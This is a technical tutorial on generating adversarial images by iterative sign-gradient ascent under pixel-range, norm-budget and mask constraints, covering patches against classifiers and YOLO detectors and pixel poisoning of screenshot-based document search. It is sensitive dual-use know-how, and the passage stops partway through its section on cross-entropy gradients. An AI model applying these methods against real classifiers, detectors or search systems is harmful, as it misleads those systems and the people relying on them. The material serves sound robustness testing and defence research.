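# Crafting adversarial images by iterative gradient ascent within the valid pixel range

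## What the attack maximises and which images it may use

An adversarial image is a picture altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The alteration is often too small for a person to notice. The usual way to make one is to measure how the model's error responds to each pixel, shift the pixels slightly in the direction that increases the error, bring any pixel that has left its permitted range back into it, and repeat from the new picture. Engineers and researchers do this to models, often their own, to find out how easily those models fail. Any such attack is defined by the number it raises and the set of images it may use.

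### Images, scores and gradients

A computer represents a greyscale image of h by w pixels as a list of h × w numbers. A colour image needs three times as many, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, scale each value to lie between 0 and 1, and most work on the subject does the same. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels and so becomes a vector x with 3,072 entries. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which is why papers give the size of a change as a fraction such as 8/255.

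A classifier is a function f that turns this vector into one raw score, or logit, per class, and predicts the class with the highest logit. The softmax function converts the logits S into probabilities that add up to 1:

P_k = exp(S_k) / Σ_i exp(S_i)

A loss function then condenses the output into a single number that is large when the model does badly. The most common is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class. The loss is a stand-in for misclassification, but a misclassified image can have a lower loss than a correctly classified one. *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with ten classes. For one altered image, the correct class has a logit of 1.438 and a probability of 30.25%, so the loss is −ln 0.3025, about 1.196. No other class has a probability above 20.24%, so the model still classifies the image correctly. A second alteration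 of the same image raises the probability of the correct class to 34.74%, which lowers the loss to 1.057, but the model now misclassifies the image because another class has a probability of 57.45%.

Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss on fixed images, while an attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise the loss. The attack uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which has one entry per pixel value. Each entry is the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. If an entry is 2.0, increasing that value by 0.01 raises the loss by roughly 0.02. Computing all 3,072 entries takes one forward pass and one backward pass through the network.

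The simplest case is a linear classifier with the score g(x) = ⟨w, x⟩ + b. Its gradient with respect to the input is the weight vector w (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017, *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*). The attacker raises the score by brightening pixels with positive weights and darkening pixels with negative weights, and the same changes work for every image. In a deep network the gradient changes from image to image, so the attacker has to recompute it after every small step.

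### The constrained problem

Write y for the correct label and δ for the change, a vector as long as x. The attacker looks for the δ that will

maximise L(f(x + δ), y)

subject to three conditions:

- 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1 for every i (the box constraint);
- ‖δ‖ ≤ ε (the norm budget, where the norm ‖·‖ is some agreed measure of size);
- δᵢ = 0 wherever Mᵢ = 0 (the pixel mask M, an array of ones and zeros that marks which pixels the attack may change).

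The images x + δ that meet all three conditions form the feasible set. For example, if a pixel value is 0.02 and the budget lets it change by at most 8/255 (about 0.031), the budget alone allows values from −0.011 to 0.051. The box constraint narrows that range to between 0 and 0.051, and a zero in the mask leaves only 0.02.

*Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) states the problem with the perturbation budget as the only constraint. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) also includes the valid pixel range, and it writes the attack as minimising a loss that is large when the model is right. Minimising this loss is equivalent to maximising its negative, but anyone who mixes code from two sources should check the sign. Leaving out the pixel range matters more, because an attack without it can "succeed" with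 pixel values that no image file can hold.

The mask is optional, and setting it to all ones gives the ordinary attack on the whole image. A mask is useful when the attacker controls only part of the scene. In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (2019), the mask covers a pair of eyeglass frames on a face. In *Detecting Patch Adversarial Attacks with Image Residuals* (2020), it is a rectangle, and with ε set to 1 the pixels inside may take any valid value. A mask can also be combined with a tight budget. The attack in *XSPA* (2026), on models that process images and text together, alters only a thin X along the two diagonals and limits how far each value there may move.

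### Measuring the size of a change

Four norms are in common use. We can compare two changes to a four-pixel greyscale image, A = (0.03, 0, −0.04, 0) and B = (0.025, 0.025, −0.025, 0.025).

| Norm | What it measures | A | B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L0 | number of pixels changed | 2 | 4 |
| L1 | sum of the absolute changes | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| L2 | square root of the sum of squared changes | 0.05 | 0.05 |
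| L∞ | largest single change | 0.04 | 0.025 |

A and B are the same size under L2, but A is smaller under L0 and L1, and B is smaller under L∞. An L∞ budget of 0.03 therefore allows B but not A, while an L0 budget of two pixels allows A but not B. According to *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2015), L0 favours a few changes of any magnitude, L1 favours localised changes but also limits their magnitude, L2 allows small changes that are less localised, and L∞ spreads tiny changes over the whole image. For colour images, Carlini and Wagner count a changed pixel once under L0, no matter how many of its three values have changed.

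None of these norms faithfully measures what people notice, and Carlini and Wagner decline to pick a best one. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call norm budgets a highly limited picture of real threats. They still use them because the budgets are precise, and because a model that fails under a small norm budget will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. A model that withstands a small norm budget may still fail under those conditions. A value of ε is meaningful only with its pixel scale, since a change from black to white is 1 on the [0, 1] scale and 255 on the [0, 255] scale.

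### What counts as success, and what the attacker knows

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class. A targeted attack must produce one particular wrong class t, so the attacker lowers the loss for t instead of raising the loss for y. The result depends on the choice of t, and Carlini and Wagner report three versions: a random wrong class, the easiest one and the hardest one. Targeting also helps a tester who would accept any error. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) uses the target only to steer the search and counts any misclassification found along the way.

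The US standards institute NIST (2025) sorts attacks by how much the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the architecture and training data, and can compute gradients directly. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing and can at most send queries. Some black-box attackers get back confidence scores or logits (score-based attacks), and others get only the predicted label (decision-based attacks). Grey-box attackers fall in between and may, for example, know the architecture but not the weights.

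Testers mostly choose the white-box setting, following a principle Carlini and colleagues take from cryptography that security should not depend on the attacker's ignorance of how the system works. They add that white-box robustness implies black-box robustness, but not the other way around. This is true for the strongest white-box attack, since an attacker with full access can also use methods that ignore the gradients, but it is false for many particular white-box attacks. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), a study of attacks that may change only a few pixels, gives an example. On two models whose training had included a gradient attack, that attack left 75–84% of the test images unbroken, while a random search that used no gradients left 35–61%.

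### Greatest loss or smallest change

The problem above fixes the budget and asks for the greatest loss. The other common formulation fixes the outcome and asks for the smallest change:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f predicting a class other than y at x + δ, and 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1 for every i

Cinà and colleagues call the two families fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks. An image keeps its label under every change of size up to ε exactly when the smallest change that flips the label is larger than ε. The main advantage of a minimum-norm attack is therefore that one run estimates robustness at every budget. Scionis and colleagues found that the ranking of defences depends heavily on the choice of ε. Under L2 on CIFAR-10, moving away from the usual value shifted 17 defences by at least five places.

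The smallest change that fools the model only just crosses the decision boundary, though, and Biggio and colleagues point out that a defender can thwart it by slightly moving the threshold. An attacker who uses the whole perturbation budget gets an image that the model misclassifies with high confidence. Such images are also more likely to fool a different model, according to *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018).

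The minimum-norm form came first for deep networks. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues looked for the image closest to x, in L2 distance, that a network would put in a chosen wrong class. As Carlini and Wagner recount it, the condition on the label made this too hard to solve directly, so Szegedy's group minimised c·‖x − x′‖² + loss(x′) instead, with x′ confined to [0, 1]. They used box-constrained L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that estimates curvature from recent gradients and respects limits on each variable, and repeated the run with different values of c to find the closest adversarial image. On some datasets the results looked identical to the originals, but *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) notes that the computation required made it impractical to train networks on them. Biggio's group independently developed a gradient attack, also in 2013 (the online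 copy of their paper dates from 2017). It already used the budgeted form, setting a maximum distance d_max and projecting back to the boundary whenever a step went too far.

### Hill climbing, with and without a gradient

Hill climbing is about the simplest way to approach the budgeted problem. It starts from a feasible image and repeatedly proposes a change that keeps the image feasible, accepting the change only if it increases the objective. This requires evaluating the model but not computing derivatives. It can be slow, because most random changes to thousands of pixel values do very little.

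Gradient ascent uses the gradient of the loss, rather than guesswork, to choose each change to the image. The gradient points in the direction of steepest increase, so a small enough step along it raises the loss unless the gradient is zero. The standard version is called projected gradient descent (PGD), although it increases the loss. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes it as gradient ascent on the cross-entropy loss, with each step followed by projection into the norm budget and clipping to [0, 1]. Under L∞, the step uses only the sign of each gradient entry.

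Unlike hill climbing, PGD accepts every step, including those that lower the loss. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* analyses how this can weaken an attack by treating every few-pixel attack as a proposal plus an acceptance rule. In its simplified model, an attacker may change 20 of 1,024 pixels, 50 pixels are helpful, and success takes 10 of those. If the gradient carries no information, an attack that accepts everything succeeds at most about once in 70 million steps, while hill climbing with random swaps needs about 300 steps. The gap was smaller on real models, where accepting every candidate left 9.1 to 29.2 percentage points more images unbroken. In these attacks a single pixel can jump across its whole range, and the gradient is least reliable for such large changes. Under a small L∞ budget the steps are short, so accepting every step should do less harm.

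### Why a failed attack proves little

Carlini and colleagues give three reasons for attacking a model. Real adversaries may attack it, and attacks can help measure how far machine perception still is from human perception. The third reason is worst-case testing, in which an attack searches for failures that random trials would probably miss. In their example, a system fails one time in a billion, so a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure.

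Testers usually report robust accuracy, which *RobustBench* (2020), a public benchmark of robust models, defines as the fraction of images that the classifier labels correctly under every allowed perturbation. Checking every perturbation is computationally intractable in general, as Doldo and colleagues note, so testers run an attack and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. If a model classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly and the attack breaks 350 of them, the tester reports 55%. The true figure cannot be higher, because each of the 350 failures comes with an adversarial image that anyone can feed to the model. It could be 50% or 20%, because the search may have missed adversarial images in the feasible sets of the 550 survivors. Certified methods, which prove that no allowed change can flip a label, give a lower bound, but RobustBench's developers found that this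 bound is often far too low.

Defences have repeatedly looked strong only because they were tested against weak attacks. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first, cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's attacks then succeeded against it on 100% of images. In 2020 Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein re-tested 49 defences with AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks. According to *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026), robust accuracy was below the published figure in all but one case, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and by more than 30 in eight.

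AutoAttack has since become the usual benchmark, and plain PGD often comes close to it. Doldo and colleagues report that on ImageNet, PGD with a fixed step size typically comes within 1% of the RobustBench ensemble's figure. But a third attack could still be stronger than both. Under L2, the ensembles that Scionis and colleagues built came at least as close as AutoAttack to the best known results on 12 of 13 defences. They used 4,000 forward and backward passes per image, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566.

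## The masked update, one step at a time

For a deep network, no formula gives the highest-loss image in the feasible set, though a simple one would exist if the loss were linear. The standard attack therefore treats the loss as linear within a short distance of the current image, takes the best step within that distance, computes a new gradient and repeats.

### Why the step keeps only the sign

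Write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. For a small change δ,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

Under an L∞ budget, each δᵢ may lie anywhere between −ε and ε, whatever the other pixels do, so the attacker can maximise each term of the sum separately. The term gᵢδᵢ cannot exceed ε|gᵢ|. It reaches that value at δᵢ = ε if gᵢ is positive and at δᵢ = −ε if gᵢ is negative. The best change is therefore

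δ = ε · sign(g)

where the sign of a number is +1, −1 or, for zero, 0. This raises the linearised loss by ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|), and no other change within the budget raises it more. Chan (2020), in *Max-Loss Attacks and Regularized Attacks*, reaches the same answer through Hölder's inequality, by which the sum of the products gᵢδᵢ is never larger than the L1 norm of g times the L∞ norm of δ.

The L∞ step moves a pixel with a gradient of 0.001 as far as one with a gradient of 1,000, because the L∞ norm depends only on the largest single change. Once one pixel has moved by ε, the others can move by up to ε without increasing the norm. Under L2, every pixel's change adds to the norm, so Chan's step is ε·g/‖g‖₂, which moves each pixel in proportion to its gradient.

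*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* shows that the gain grows with the number of pixels. Suppose all 3,072 gradient entries of a CIFAR-10 image have a magnitude of 0.1 and ε is 8/255. The sign step then raises the linearised loss by about 9.6. Moving each value up or down by ε at random gives an expected gain of zero and a typical change of about 0.17 in either direction.

The box constraint and the pixel mask fit into the same argument. Pixel i may take any value between

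loᵢ = max(0, xᵢ − ε) and hiᵢ = min(1, xᵢ + ε)

unless the mask freezes it at xᵢ. The best image for a linear loss has every free pixel with a positive gradient at hiᵢ and every free pixel with a negative gradient at loᵢ. A sign step of length ε, multiplied by the mask and clipped to these limits, lands exactly there. Clipping is therefore part of the exact solution to the linear problem.

### From one step to many

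In 2014, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack that takes one such step from the original image. For logistic regression the step is exact, because the loss depends on the image only through a linear score. On MNIST, a standard set of small handwritten digits, the attack with ε = 0.25 raised the error of one such model, trained to tell 3s from 7s, from 1.6% to 99%. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, so people can still read the digits after a change of that size. The attack also made a deep network misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

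For a deep network the step is only an approximation. Many networks are piecewise linear, which means that the space of images divides into regions and the network is exactly linear inside each one. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* blames adversarial images on networks being too linear, which suggests that an image and its FGSM version should lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found that they lie in different regions. The line between them also crosses more boundaries than a line in a random direction, so the gradient at the original image can become inaccurate well before the step ends. For this reason, the lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) strongly discourage using FGSM for attack or defence.

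The remedy is to take shorter steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, did this on the 0–255 pixel scale, moving each value by one grey level at a time. After each step they clipped every pixel with the formula

min{255, X + ε, max{0, X − ε, X′}}

where X is the original value and X′ the proposed one. This enforces the norm budget and the box constraint together. They ran 10 steps for ε = 8 and 36 for ε = 32, enough to reach the edge of the budget with a few steps to spare.

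Kurakin and colleagues compared the two methods on all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 1,000 classes. The single step halved the classifier's accuracy at small values of ε, but raising ε to 32 lowered it almost no further. Beyond that, accuracy fell towards zero, largely because the change made the picture unrecognizable to people too. For ε below 48, the iterative method lowered accuracy more than the single step did, with much finer changes, but larger values of ε did not make it more effective. A targeted variant subtracts the sign step instead of adding it, to lower the loss for a chosen wrong class.

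Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the loop the form that most testers now use. They described it as PGD on the negative loss, ran it from several random points inside the budget and kept the best result, a practice called restarting. Their test models were fairly hard to fool because they had already trained on PGD images. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, robust accuracy was 56.1% after one step, 50.0% after seven and 45.8% after 20. On MNIST with ε = 0.3, it was 95.6% after one step, 93.2% after 40 and 89.3% after 100 steps from each of 20 starting points. Stopping at one step would have overstated the CIFAR-10 model's robustness by more than ten percentage points.

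One-step attacks can mislead a tester far more than that. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on FGSM images with a large ε, the networks overfitted to that narrow set of images and had no robustness to PGD.

### The loop

Here L is the loss, f the model, M the mask and T the number of steps. All operations apply to each pixel value separately.

```
lo = max(0, x − ε)
hi = min(1, x + ε)
z  = clip(x + M · r, lo, hi)        # r: random values in [−ε, ε]
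best = x or z, whichever has the higher score

repeat T times:
    g = gradient of L(f(z), y) with respect to z
    z = clip(z + α · M · sign(g), lo, hi)
    if score(z) > score(best):
        best = z

return best
```

The score can be a pair of numbers. The first is 1 if the model misclassifies z and 0 if not, and the second is the loss. The code compares the first numbers and uses the loss only to break ties. The loss alone is not enough, because a misclassified image can have a lower loss than a correctly classified one. Scoring adds almost no computation, because the forward pass that scores z is also used to compute the next gradient.

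The loop keeps the best image because PGD accepts steps that lower the loss and its images can fall into a cycle, so the last image may fail even if an earlier one succeeded. The random start needs the mask too. If the start is unmasked, the attack changes protected pixels before the first gradient step.

The step size and the number of steps also have to suit the budget. An attack that starts from the original image and takes ten steps of ε/20 can use at most half of its budget. Clipping is the usual way to keep pixels valid when taking sign steps, though some attacks instead compute each pixel with a function whose output always stays in the valid range.

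### Four pixels, three steps

Take a greyscale image with four pixels, x = (0.02, 0.50, 0.97, 0.30), and a mask M = (1, 1, 1, 0), which freezes the last pixel. Let ε = 0.10 and α = 0.04, and suppose the gradient stays at g = (−2, 1, 3, 5). To keep the arithmetic simple, the attack starts from the original image instead of a random point.

The signs of the gradient are (−1, 1, 1, 1). Multiplying by the mask gives (−1, 1, 1, 0), and multiplying by α gives a step of (−0.04, 0.04, 0.04, 0).

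- Step 1 proposes (−0.02, 0.54, 1.01, 0.30). Pixel 1 is below 0 and pixel 3 is above 1, so clipping gives (0, 0.54, 1.00, 0.30).
- Step 2 proposes (−0.04, 0.58, 1.04, 0.30), and clipping gives (0, 0.58, 1.00, 0.30).
- Step 3 proposes (−0.04, 0.62, 1.04, 0.30). Pixel 2 has now passed its budget limit of 0.60, so clipping gives (0, 0.60, 1.00, 0.30).

The linear gain is the sum of each pixel's change multiplied by its gradient.

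| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Linear gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | −2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | |
| Allowed values | 0 to 0.12 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.87 to 1.00 | 0.30 only | |
| Original image | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0 |
| After step 1 | 0 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| After step 2 | 0 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| After step 3 | 0 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.23 |

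The final change is (−0.02, 0.10, 0.03, 0), which gives 0.04 + 0.10 + 0.09 = 0.23. A fourth step would change nothing, because every free pixel has reached the end of its range.

With the mask but no box constraint, the attack would end at (−0.08, 0.60, 1.07, 0.30) and gain 0.60, so someone who forgets to clip to the pixel range would report a gain 2.6 times the correct one. Without the mask as well, pixel 4 would rise to 0.40 and bring the total to 1.10. Under both constraints, pixel 2 contributes the most to the final gain even though it has the weakest gradient of the four, because it is the only free pixel that can take its full step without leaving the valid range.

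A single step of 0.10, masked and clipped, would have reached the same image, as the derivation predicts for a constant gradient. On a real network the gradient changes along the way, and with short steps the direction can be updated to match.

### Patches

A patch attack changes only a small region, often a square, with ε set to 1. Two values between 0 and 1 never differ by more than 1, so only the box constraint limits the pixels inside the patch.

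Unlike a patch attack, an attack on the whole image needs a budget. Mądry and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that an attacker who may move every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, which would fool any classifier. A patch attack is a meaningful test without a budget only because the mask leaves most of the picture unchanged.

In the four-pixel example, suppose the attacker controls only pixel 4 but may give it any valid value. Raising it from 0.30 to 1.00 gives a linear gain of 3.5, more than three times what all four pixels could achieve together with ε = 0.10. At α = 0.04 this takes 18 steps. The gain of 3.5 assumes that the gradient stays at 5 over most of the pixel's range, which is much less plausible than over a distance of 0.10. Patch attacks therefore need more steps than small-budget attacks, both to cover the distance and to recompute the gradient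 as it changes.

*Detecting Patch Adversarial Attacks with Image Residuals* shows that a patch attack succeeds more often with a larger budget. The attack altered a rectangle with sides of four to eight pixels on CIFAR-10 images, at 128 random positions with 256 images each. It succeeded 15.9% of the time with ε = 8/255, 25.6% with 16/255, 62.8% with 64/255 and 82.2% with no limit except the valid pixel range. The paper's printed update clips each step, rather than the total change, to the interval from 0 to ε. Taken literally, this discards every step that would darken a pixel and puts no limit on the total change.

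On larger images a patch can be proportionally smaller. *PatchZero* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) placed patches covering 2% of the picture at random positions in ImageNet photographs and ran 100 steps of 0.01, just enough for a pixel to cross its whole range. Accuracy fell from 81.6% to 14.4%. When Xu and colleagues filled the patched area with the average colour, accuracy returned to 81.4%, so nearly all the damage came from the pattern rather than from hiding part of the image.

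A variant of PGD that adjusts its own step size cut accuracy further, to 9.4%, with a budget of only 0.3. Every patch that fits a budget of 0.3 also fits a budget of 1, so plain PGD must have missed many adversarial patches within its budget.

### Adding to pixels or replacing them

There are two ways to write a patch. The attacker can add a change δ to the original pixels,

z = x + M · δ

or replace the pixels with new values p,

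z = (1 − M) · x + M · p

For a single image with no perturbation budget inside the patch, optimizing the replacement p is equivalent to optimizing the perturbation δ = p − x. The gradient inside the patch is the same, and the same clipped sign steps lead to the same images. However, p must be clipped to between 0 and 1, while δᵢ must be clipped to between −xᵢ and 1 − xᵢ. Code that clips δ to between 0 and 1 can only brighten pixels.

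The choice between adding a pattern and replacing pixels matters more when one patch must work on many images. Adding 0.4 turns a pixel of 0.3 into 0.7 but a pixel of 0.9 into 1.0 after clipping, so an added pattern's appearance depends on the background. Replacement correctly models a printed sticker, which covers whatever is behind it. Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, note that the original adversarial patch, from 2017, used replacement. It was a printable sticker that made several ImageNet classifiers output "toaster".

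### Moving the mask during the attack

Replacement also makes it easy to move the patch. If the code rebuilds z from the original image at every step, the pixels that the patch leaves behind return to their original values.

Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020), in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, used the masked update to search for the best patch position and pattern together. Their attack placed an 8 × 8 patch on 32 × 32 images, keeping it off the central 10 × 10 pixels so that it could not simply hide the object. Each iteration began with a masked, clipped sign step on the patch values. The attack then tried shifting the patch by two pixels, either in all four directions or in one random direction, and made the shift that raised the loss most, if any did. Trying all four directions multiplies the number of forward passes by five. The patch values moved with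 the mask, and the attack returned the patch with the highest loss from any iteration.

Rao and colleagues counted an image as a failure if the model misclassified it before or after the attack. They took the worst result over 33 restarts.

| Model and test set | Patch at one fixed position | Patch at random positions | Patch that moves, four directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training, CIFAR-10 | 99.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
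| Ordinary training, traffic signs | 12.5% | 95.4% | 98.8% |
| Trained on randomly placed patches, CIFAR-10 | 51.0% | 60.9% | 63.3% |
| Trained on moving patches, CIFAR-10 | 27.9% | 39.6% | 45.1% |

On the traffic signs, a patch in one fixed place made an undefended model look fairly safe, but most of that apparent safety disappeared once the attack tried random positions. Moving the patch during the attack added 2.4 to 8.6 points on the four CIFAR-10 models that had trained on patches, two of which appear in the table. A tester with limited computing time should therefore try many positions first and optimise the movement afterwards.

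The number of steps mattered even more. Against the model trained on randomly placed patches, an attack with random placement and three restarts produced an error of 16.4% with 10 steps, 18.1% with 100 and 57.2% with 1,000. A tester who compared only 10 and 100 steps could easily have concluded that the attack had converged and reported a robust accuracy of 82% instead of 43%.

### Where the mask goes when the optimiser has a memory

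With plain sign steps, the code can multiply the mask into either the gradient or the step with the same result, since the sign of zero is zero. But many attacks use momentum, which replaces the gradient with a running total of past gradients, such as v ← 0.9v + g. Others use the Adam optimiser, which divides a running average of the gradient by a running estimate of its size.

Masking only the gradient is still safe if the mask never changes and the running total starts at zero. It stops being safe when the total contains values from outside the current mask, which can happen if the mask has moved or the code has carried over the optimiser's state from another image or restart.

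Suppose the mask covers pixel 4 of the example for one step, during which v becomes 5 and the pixel rises from 0.30 to 0.34, and the mask then moves away. The masked gradient is now zero, but v is 4.5 on the next step, then 4.05, and it keeps shrinking without changing sign. A sign step along v therefore keeps raising the pixel by the full 0.04 until it reaches its budget limit of 0.40, even though the mask no longer covers it. With Adam's usual settings and a previously steady gradient, the pixel would drift by about nine more step lengths before it stopped. Some versions of Adam also shrink every value slightly at each step, whatever its gradient.

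Multiplying the final step by the mask prevents all of this. The code can also apply the mask to the accumulated change, which undoes any earlier leak. Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) do this in *MIP against Agent*, where they attack part of a computer screen. After every optimiser step, they multiply the total change by the mask, round it to whole pixel values, project it into the norm budget and clip the result to the valid pixel range.

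### One patch against an object detector

Lee and Kolter avoided the problem by storing the patch as an array of its own, so that there were no outside pixels for momentum to alter. Their target was YOLOv3, a network that draws boxes around the objects in a picture and names them. They wanted a single patch that would stop it from detecting anything, even objects far from the patch. The update was

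p ← clip(p + α · sign(gradient), 0, 1)

with the gradient taken on a different picture each time. For the main test, the code also rotated, resized and repositioned the patch at random and changed its brightness, so that the patch would work under varied conditions. A run took 300,000 iterations with momentum of 0.9, and Lee and Kolter kept the best of five random restarts. The patch was 80 to 120 pixels wide in a picture of 416 × 416, or about 4–8% of the area.

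Lee and Kolter compared their method with DPatch, a 2018 method that never clipped its patches to the valid range. DPatch also trains the patch so that the detector reports the patch itself as an object, while Lee and Kolter raise the detector's loss on the real objects. The comparison uses mean average precision (mAP), a score out of 100 that rises when a detector finds objects and falls when it makes false detections. The score depends on how confident the detector must be before a detection counts.

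| Confidence threshold | No patch | DPatch, unclipped | Lee and Kolter, unclipped | DPatch, clipped | Lee and Kolter, clipped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 55.4 | 9.2 | 0.25 | 39.6 | 13.8 |
| 0.1 | 50.3 | 7.2 | 0.1 | 34.7 | 10.4 |
| 0.5 | 40.9 | 4.9 | 0.05 | 26.8 | 7.2 |

DPatch went from a very strong attack to a weak one when its pixels were clipped, which shows how misleading results on impossible images can be. The table does not isolate the effect of clipping, because the unclipped patches stayed at a fixed size in the top-left corner, while the clipped ones also had to work under random changes of position, size and angle. Lee and Kolter's conclusion that mAP falls from 55.4 to single digits mixes two thresholds. The clipped patch lowers mAP from 40.9 to 7.2 at one threshold and from 55.4 to 13.8 at the other, which is still a large drop. A printed copy of the patch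 also worked in front of a webcam, although it had less effect on distant objects.

Newer detectors remain vulnerable when the attacker can use their gradients. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026), patches optimised on YOLOv9 and placed on people cut its mAP to 6.95 on a pedestrian dataset. Patches made for other models have much less effect. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) tested such patches on YOLO versions 8 to 11 and found drops of only three to four points. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) repeatedly hardened YOLOv10 by training it on patches, then optimised new patches against the hardened model. The hardened versions performed better, but the new patches still kept them below normal performance.

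### Changing only the margin

A patch can go in a margin added around the image, where it covers nothing. In *Document Screenshot Retrievers are Vulnerable to Pixel Poisoning Attacks*, Zhuang, Khramtsova and colleagues (2025) attacked search systems that store each document as a picture of the page and rank the pages by their similarity to a query. The attacker wants one page to rank highly for unrelated queries. One of their three methods shrinks the page slightly, surrounds it with a white margin and changes only the margin, so the text stays intact. White is already the upper limit of the pixel range, so at the first step the box constraint allows only changes that darken a pixel.

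The other two methods can change the whole page. One updates the pixels directly, and the other learns a layer of noise that the attacker adds to the page. Zhuang and colleagues started from 100 pages that ranked near the bottom of a collection of about 1.2 million. They optimised each page for 3,000 steps on a set of training queries, then inserted it into the collection and tested it on 3,610 new queries. The table gives the share of new queries for which the altered page appeared among the top ten results.

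| Search system | Pixels changed directly | Noise added | Margin only (20%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DSE | 41.9% | 41.0% | 40.0% |
| ColPali | 26.4% | 8.9% | 9.9% |

Restricting the attack to the margin lowered its success rate by less than two points on DSE but eliminated nearly two thirds of the successes on ColPali. Zhuang and colleagues conclude from the ColPali results that changing pixels directly works better there. Without other limits, adding noise and replacing pixels can produce the same images, so the noise method's weakness probably comes from how the attack bounds the noise. The update as printed clips the noise instead of the sum of noise and page. If it clips to the ordinary pixel range, the noise can only brighten the page, and a mostly white page can't get much brighter. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because the noise method did almost as well as direct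 changes on DSE.

Two details in the formulas are worth checking when reimplementing these attacks. The direct method subtracts the sign step and the noise method adds it, although both formulas use the same symbol for the loss. The margin method updates the pixels where the mask is 0, which is the reverse of the usual convention.

With a small group of known queries, all three methods put the altered page first every time. In a follow-up test on a single page, a 3% margin was enough to put the page in the top five for every known query. Results varied on unfamiliar collections, where one page with an altered margin reached DSE's top five for 67% of the queries in one collection and for none in another.

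To keep the page readable, Zhuang and colleagues also tried changing only the 0.1% to 5% of pixels with the largest gradients at each step. For the known queries, 0.5–1% was enough to reach the top five every time. This works like a mask that the attack redraws at every step, so it limits how many pixels change in one step but not how many have changed by the end. An attack with a strict limit on the total also needs a fixed mask or an L0 projection.

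Studies from 2025 and 2026 apply the same constraints to screenshots that AI agents read, including work by Aichberger and colleagues, *AgentHijack* (2026) and *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (2026).

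## Choosing the objective to climb

A sign step ignores the size of the gradient, so the attack works even when the gradient is tiny, as long as its signs are right. But with cross-entropy, the most common loss, floating-point rounding can reverse the signs or turn the whole gradient into zeros. PGD can then fail even on a model that is easy to fool.

### How cross-entropy goes flat

As before, S stands for the logits, P for the probabilities and y for the correct class. The cross-entropy loss is

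CE = −ln P_y = −S_y + ln Σ_i exp(S_i)

and its gradient with respect to the image is

∇CE = (P_y − 1)∇S_y + Σ_{i≠y} P_i ∇S_i

where ∇S_i is the gradient of logit i. The weight on the correct class is the distance of P_y from 1, and the weight on each wrong class is that class's probability. If the model is right and almost certain, every weight is close to zero, and so is the whole gradient.

With two classes, of which class 1 is correct, the formula reduces to P_2(∇S_2 − ∇S_1). P_2 equals 1/(1 + exp(gap)), where the gap is S_1 − S_2. If brightening a pixel raises S_1 at a rate of 3 and S_2 at a rate of 2, it helps the correct class more than the wrong one, so the attacker should darken the pixel. The table compares the exact gradient with its value in 32-bit arithmetic, the usual precision.

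| Gap between the logits | P_2 | Exact gradient | Computed gradient | Resulting sign step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.12 | −0.12 | −0.12 | darken (right) |
| 10 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | −4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | −4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | darken (right) |
| 20 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | −2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | +4.1 × 10⁻⁹ | brighten (wrong) |
| 110 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁸ | −1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁸ | 0 | none |

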